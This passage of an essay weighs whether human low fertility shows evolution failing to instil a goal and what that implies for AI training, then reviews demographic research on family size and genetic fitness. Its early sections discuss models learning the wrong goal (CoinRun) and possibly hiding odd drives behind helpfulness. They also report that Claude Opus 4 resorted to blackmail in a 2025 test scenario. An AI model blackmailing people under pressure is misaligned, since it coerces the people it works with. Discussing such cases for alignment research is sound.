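Kaj Sotala questions the first step of the argument. He sees fitness as a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait in a given environment, not as a fixed target. Bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote do well in some conditions but lose out in others, because making both takes energy. Selection can therefore push the same trait in opposite directions. By contrast, the training of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, always rewarded winning. If nothing ever pushed human minds steadily towards one goal, it is unsurprising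 that they lack it, and an AI trained on a single goal from the start might turn out differently.

The usual reply is that the argument requires only drives whose effects have changed over time, not a single target. Curiosity and fear of death are ancient, for example, but for most of history they could not lead anyone to eradicate smallpox. Sotala accepts that behaviour can shift in this way but rejects the stronger conclusion that it will shift catastrophically, noting that most people still want children. His objection weakens the claim about outcomes because it makes it harder to say what failure would mean. People still lack interest in fitness, but his objection makes this less surprising and therefore less worrying as a precedent.

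### Is natural selection like training an AI?

Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that evolution does not train minds. Genes set up how the brain learns and its innate rewards, and each person then learns what to want over a lifetime. On this view, an AI's training corresponds to a person's childhood, and natural selection to the choice of a network's design. The argument also implies that modern people did not train in one environment and then move to another, because they grew up in a world that already had contraception and ice cream.

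*The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that no genome could reliably make adults want something as abstract as genetic fitness, whatever their upbringing. Selection's failure to do so is therefore weak evidence about AI training, which sets the network's connections directly. Hubinger and colleagues had noted the same difference in 2019. If Pope is right, both claims about people can still be true, but the inference from people to AI is much weaker.

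In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue by Zack Davis, a pessimistic character grants that evolution and AI training differ but denies that the differences matter. CoinRun is a better answer to Pope's and Sotala's objections. Its training adjusted the network directly and used one unchanging reward, and the agent still learned the wrong goal, so neither objection rules out the same failure in AI. But the researchers could largely prevent the failure by moving the coin in one training level out of fifty, whereas natural selection could not expose our ancestors to modern life in advance. Partly for such reasons, *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* compares training to animal breeding, in which breeders choose what to select for. That seems closer to what AI companies do, although it leaves out the sudden change of circumstances that made the human example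 interesting.

Another view is that the analogy with evolution is no longer needed, because researchers can now test how AI systems behave outside their training. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that although most wars kill fewer than a million people, it would be absurd to estimate the casualties of a particular war from that fact when there is direct evidence about the war itself. *Alignment will happen by default* takes an optimistic view of the test results, saying that companies have applied more and more reinforcement learning and the models have come out "really nice and somewhat naive".

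In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model that wants to help will behave the same in ordinary use as a model with odder drives that happen to coincide with helping. Only unusual cases can distinguish the two, as with the CoinRun agent. One of their examples is Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model that resorted to blackmail in a 2025 test scenario. The test shows that a generally helpful model can behave very badly under pressure, but a single contrived scenario can't show what the model would pursue elsewhere.

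Soares had said in 2022 that he would not count good answers to moral questions as evidence that alignment is easy. He conceded that, on his view, sceptics would probably remain sceptical until it was too late. This weakens his position by making it difficult to test. The objection from direct evidence does not dispute either claim about people, only how much weight they deserve. Experiments on AI are clearly better evidence than human birth rates for estimating how often training goes wrong. They are less informative about the case Soares had in mind, an AI with far more power and freedom than any that researchers have tested.

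## Does having fewer children reduce genetic success?

A couple with two children can have more descendants than a couple with four if the two children grow up healthier, richer and better able to raise families. Small families are maladaptive if they lower genetic fitness in their current environment. Researchers test this by counting grandchildren and later descendants.

If a couple has n children and each of them has m children, the couple has n × m grandchildren. A couple whose two children have three each has six grandchildren, while a couple whose four children have two each has eight. The larger family ends up with fewer grandchildren only if doubling the number of children more than halves the number each of them has. Selection depends on relative success, so the comparison has to be between people living at the same time and place.

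In 1998, the anthropologist Monique Borgerhoff Mulder reviewed three evolutionary explanations of low fertility. Small families might be the best way to leave descendants in a modern economy. They might be a by-product of desires that evolved in a different environment. Or people might copy a preference for small families from one another, regardless of the effect on their genetic success.

### Small families as the best strategy

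Parents in the Galor–Weil model have fewer children so that they can educate them. The adaptive explanation adds that the children's advantages eventually lead to more descendants. A family that divides its wealth among many heirs may leave them too poor to marry, whereas a family with one or two heirs keeps its position and can survive a famine or a depression.

Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and colleagues tested this explanation in 1995 with a survey of 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Children from smaller families got more education and earned more, as the explanation predicts. But men with fewer children also had fewer grandchildren, almost in proportion.

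That survey stopped at grandchildren and included only men. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) had much better data for *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*. They followed 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to find all their descendants up to 2009. They estimated how many more children each living descendant would have at Swedish rates, and multiplied that number by the share of genes the descendant had inherited from the original cohort member. For example, a grandchild expected to have 1.6 more children would add 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4 to the total.

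Children from families of one or two had school marks a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families of seven or more, and they were more likely to go to university. Some of this advantage lasted as far as the great-grandchildren, but it did not make later generations more likely to survive or marry, or lead them to have more children. The average cohort member had 1.7 children, but estimated fitness rose roughly linearly with the number of children a person had, even among the largest families.

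The Swedish study covers one region of a country with a strong welfare state, and it leaves out the help people give their relatives' children. Such help would have to be very effective to change the result, since a niece or nephew carries half as many of a person's genes as a child does. Goodman and colleagues also had no genetic data. Augustine Kong and colleagues (2017) used genetic data from Iceland and found that gene variants associated with more schooling became slightly rarer between the 1910 and 1990 birth cohorts, because carriers had fewer children and had them later.

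Defenders of the adaptive explanation can still argue that having fewer children will increase genetic success later, in some crisis that rich families survive and poor ones don't. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, notes that researchers who modelled this found it extremely difficult to create conditions in which small, late-breeding families outlast large ones.

### Why early Quebec was different

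Galor and Klemp (2014), in *The Biocultural Origins of Human Capital Formation*, found an advantage for moderate fertility in genealogies of nearly half a million people in early Quebec. The version they published in 2019 has the same main result. They compared couples by the time between their wedding and first birth rather than by family size, because couples who chose to have fewer children might have differed in other ways. In a society where people married in order to have children, this interval depends largely on biology and luck.

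Couples who took 65 weeks to have their first child left the most descendants in the long run, although the median couple took 53 weeks. Compared with couples who took 38 weeks, they had 0.3 fewer children but 0.4 more grandchildren and nearly 16 more great-great-grandchildren. Their children were more likely to survive, marry, and be educated, and they married earlier.

"Moderate" here is relative to families in the sample, which averaged nearly ten children, so 0.3 fewer is a difference of about 3%. The result is not evidence that stopping at two would increase genetic success. Any genetic change would also have been slow, since genes accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the interval.

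The most likely reason for the contrast with Sweden is that an extra child no longer affects its siblings in the same way. In early Quebec, it reduced their chances of surviving and marrying. In modern Sweden, nearly all children survive and few adults are too poor to have a family, so extra parental investment goes into schooling and income, which no longer produce more grandchildren. A study of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland, *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa, 2008), is consistent with this explanation. It found that in landless families each additional birth added less to a mother's fitness than the one before, but not in families that owned land.

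The economic cost of an extra sibling, by contrast, seems to grow with development. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* (Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2016) reports that in developing countries the best evidence of competition between siblings comes from cities and more developed populations. So parents today have good economic reasons to want few children, even though having few does not benefit their genes.

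### Old desires in a new environment

Kaplan's own explanation starts with hunter-gatherers. *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) argues that richer hunter-gatherer families have more children without planning to, because nearly all their wealth is food and well-fed women conceive more easily. Parents also teach their children skills, and stop when further teaching adds little.

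Money changed how both mechanisms work. A higher salary does not make a woman ovulate more often, and in a modern labour market more education can keep raising a person's income long after the age at which a young hunter would have learned all he needed. Parents with the old psychology therefore keep investing in each child and have fewer of them. They also spend longer on their own education and on finding a partner. Many start so late that they have fewer children than they wanted, and contraception prevents the unplanned pregnancies that would once have made up the difference. If this account is right, children from small families should be richer but should not leave more descendants, and the Swedish data show that pattern.

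The desire for status may also no longer lead people to have more children. Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, surveyed men in Quebec and found no correlation between social status and number of children. He then used their sexual histories to estimate how many conceptions they would have caused without contraception. The estimates rose with status, which explained up to 62% of their variation. Pérusse concluded that high-status men would still have more children without contraception and monogamy.

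The estimate assumes that people would have had the same sex lives without contraception. Women who risked pregnancy would probably have turned down many of these men, and men may exaggerate their sex lives. The finding is reasonable evidence that status still attracts partners, but weaker evidence about how many children would have resulted. It also concerns differences between men, so it cannot explain why average fertility fell.

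Contraception is the usual example of a mismatch between old desires and new conditions, but Colleran points out that hardly anyone has built a theoretical model of fertility decline on this idea. In Kaplan's more detailed theory, people use contraception to carry out a decision they already had economic reasons to make.

### Small-family norms that spread by imitation

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson proposed in the 1980s that a preference can spread even if people who hold it have fewer children as a result. People learn from teachers, employers and celebrities as well as from their parents. Far fewer people can become chief executives than can become parents. Those who put off having children have a better chance of reaching such a position, where they are more visible to the next generation than an ordinary parent is.

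A simplified version of their model shows when this works. Suppose people learn a preference for small families from a parent with probability 1 − w, and from some prominent person with probability w. Those who hold the preference have a fraction s fewer children, but are a fraction b more likely to become prominent. While the preference is rare, it spreads if

w b > (1 − w) s.

Let s be 0.25. If prominent people account for a fifth of what others learn (w = 0.2), the preference spreads only if it more than doubles its holders' chance of becoming prominent. If they account for half, it needs to raise that chance by more than 25%. Mass schooling and mass media raise w, so they can help spread a preference that would have died out in a village where children learned mostly from their parents.

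Lesley Newson and colleagues expect relatives to encourage childbearing slightly more than friends do, because relatives have a genetic interest in a person's children. When people move to cities, they have less contact with relatives, and the norm in favour of large families weakens over generations. In role-playing experiments in 2007, people's judgements about reproductive decisions depended on whether they were playing a relative. Colleran objects that the measured effects of kin on fertility vary widely and that relatives often have conflicting interests.

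Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. In *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline*, Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues (2014) studied 22 Polish communities with high fertility. The average education of a woman's community had a larger effect on fertility decline than her own education did. This would fit with women copying their neighbours, though well-educated communities may also offer better jobs. When Mary Shenk and colleagues (2013) compared explanations using data from rural Bangladesh, the economic ones did better.

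Cultural models are most convincing about how low fertility spreads. They can explain why families in neighbouring provinces with a common language began to shrink at about the same time, as the Princeton project found in Europe. But most assume that high-status people already have few children, which is part of what needs explaining. Colleran therefore suggests that different causes may have started the decline, spread it and kept fertility low. Kaplan's theory and Boyd and Richerson's could each be right about a different stage.

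### Will selection raise birth rates again?

If people with more children leave more descendants, and their children tend to share whatever made them have large families, fertility should eventually rise. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, put this into a population forecast. Their rule, for countries that have completed the transition, is

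change in fertility per generation = h² (θ − f).

Here f is the average number of children per woman, θ is the size of the family that the average child comes from, and h² is heritability, the share of the variation in fertility that genes account for. θ is larger than f because larger families contribute more children to the average. If one woman has one child and another has three, f is 2 and θ is (1 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.5.

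Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that random births would produce. This makes θ equal to f + 1, so fertility rises by h² every generation, whatever its level. They set h² at 0.3, in the middle of the usual estimates from studies of twins and families. With a generation of 30 years, fertility rises by 0.05 every five years. In their projection, Europe's fertility rate reaches 2.46 by 2100, compared with 1.83 under the UN's method at the time, and world population is 12.4 billion and still growing.

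So far the prediction has done badly. European fertility has fallen from about 1.6 children per woman in the early 2010s to about 1.4 now. In an earlier paper, whose abstract appears in First Things' *Fertility Is Going to Go Up*, Collins and Oliver Richards treated a recent rise in rich countries as the start of a general recovery, but that rise reversed too. A decade or two is too short to rule out slow genetic change, but these declines show that other influences can easily outweigh it. World fertility fell by about three children per woman in the two generations after 1963, roughly five times as fast as selection raises it in this model.

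Cultural change could keep fertility low even when selection favours larger families. Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist (2014) modelled a population in which people inherit preferences from their parents but can also copy a low-fertility way of life from others. Fertility falls when this way of life first appears, then recovers as the descendants of people who resisted it become a larger share of the population. In a second version of the model, new ways of life keep appearing and children's preferences often differ from their parents'. People who would have resisted one low-fertility way of life may adopt the next, and fertility can stay low indefinitely.

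*Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, 2022) shows that population can shrink even if no new ways of life emerge. Suppose women in a high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters each and 80% of the daughters stay in the group. Each woman is then replaced by only 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 women, so without recruits the group shrinks by 4% a generation. In the paper's fuller example, a quarter of the low-fertility group's daughters also join the high-fertility group, and total population still falls by just over 1% a generation.

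High-fertility groups are also having fewer children. Arenberg and colleagues compared women born between 1950 and 1989 in 48 mostly developing countries and found that the number of children they had by age 30 fell in 46. They also divided India into 16 groups by region, religion, education and type of settlement, and the number fell in every group. In France, according to *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?*, the link between how many children a woman had and how many her parents had was half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for those born in the late 1920s.

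In his Overcoming Bias post *How Long Will Population Fall?*, the economist Robin Hanson questioned the forecast that fertility would recover. One of the forecast's authors replied there that it was fair to ask whether fertility would return to replacement level, and that the interaction with culture needed more research. Selection probably favours larger families today, but whether it raises birth rates this century depends mostly on whether the number of children people want stops falling for other reasons.

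### Have people failed by selection's standard?

If having a small family were the best long-term genetic strategy, low birth rates would not be evidence that humans now fail to achieve fitness. The studies in Albuquerque and Uppsala make it unlikely that small families are the best strategy in rich countries. Most people there could have left more descendants by having more children, though the minority with large families have done well genetically.

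If low fertility is a by-product of old desires, the claim is true for the reason writers on AI alignment usually give, which is that people's desires have stayed much the same while the effects of those desires have changed.

The claim is also true if small-family norms spread by imitation, but for a different reason. In that case, people's preferences themselves have changed, because people learn from others who have no genetic interest in their having children. Natural selection gave people the ability to learn this way, but the preferences they pick up can spread without benefiting their genes.

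If selection raised fertility again, the failure would be temporary for the population, though not for people whose family lines had died out in the meantime. This could happen without anyone starting to care about genetic fitness, because the descendants of people who wanted large families, for whatever reason, would gradually replace everyone else.
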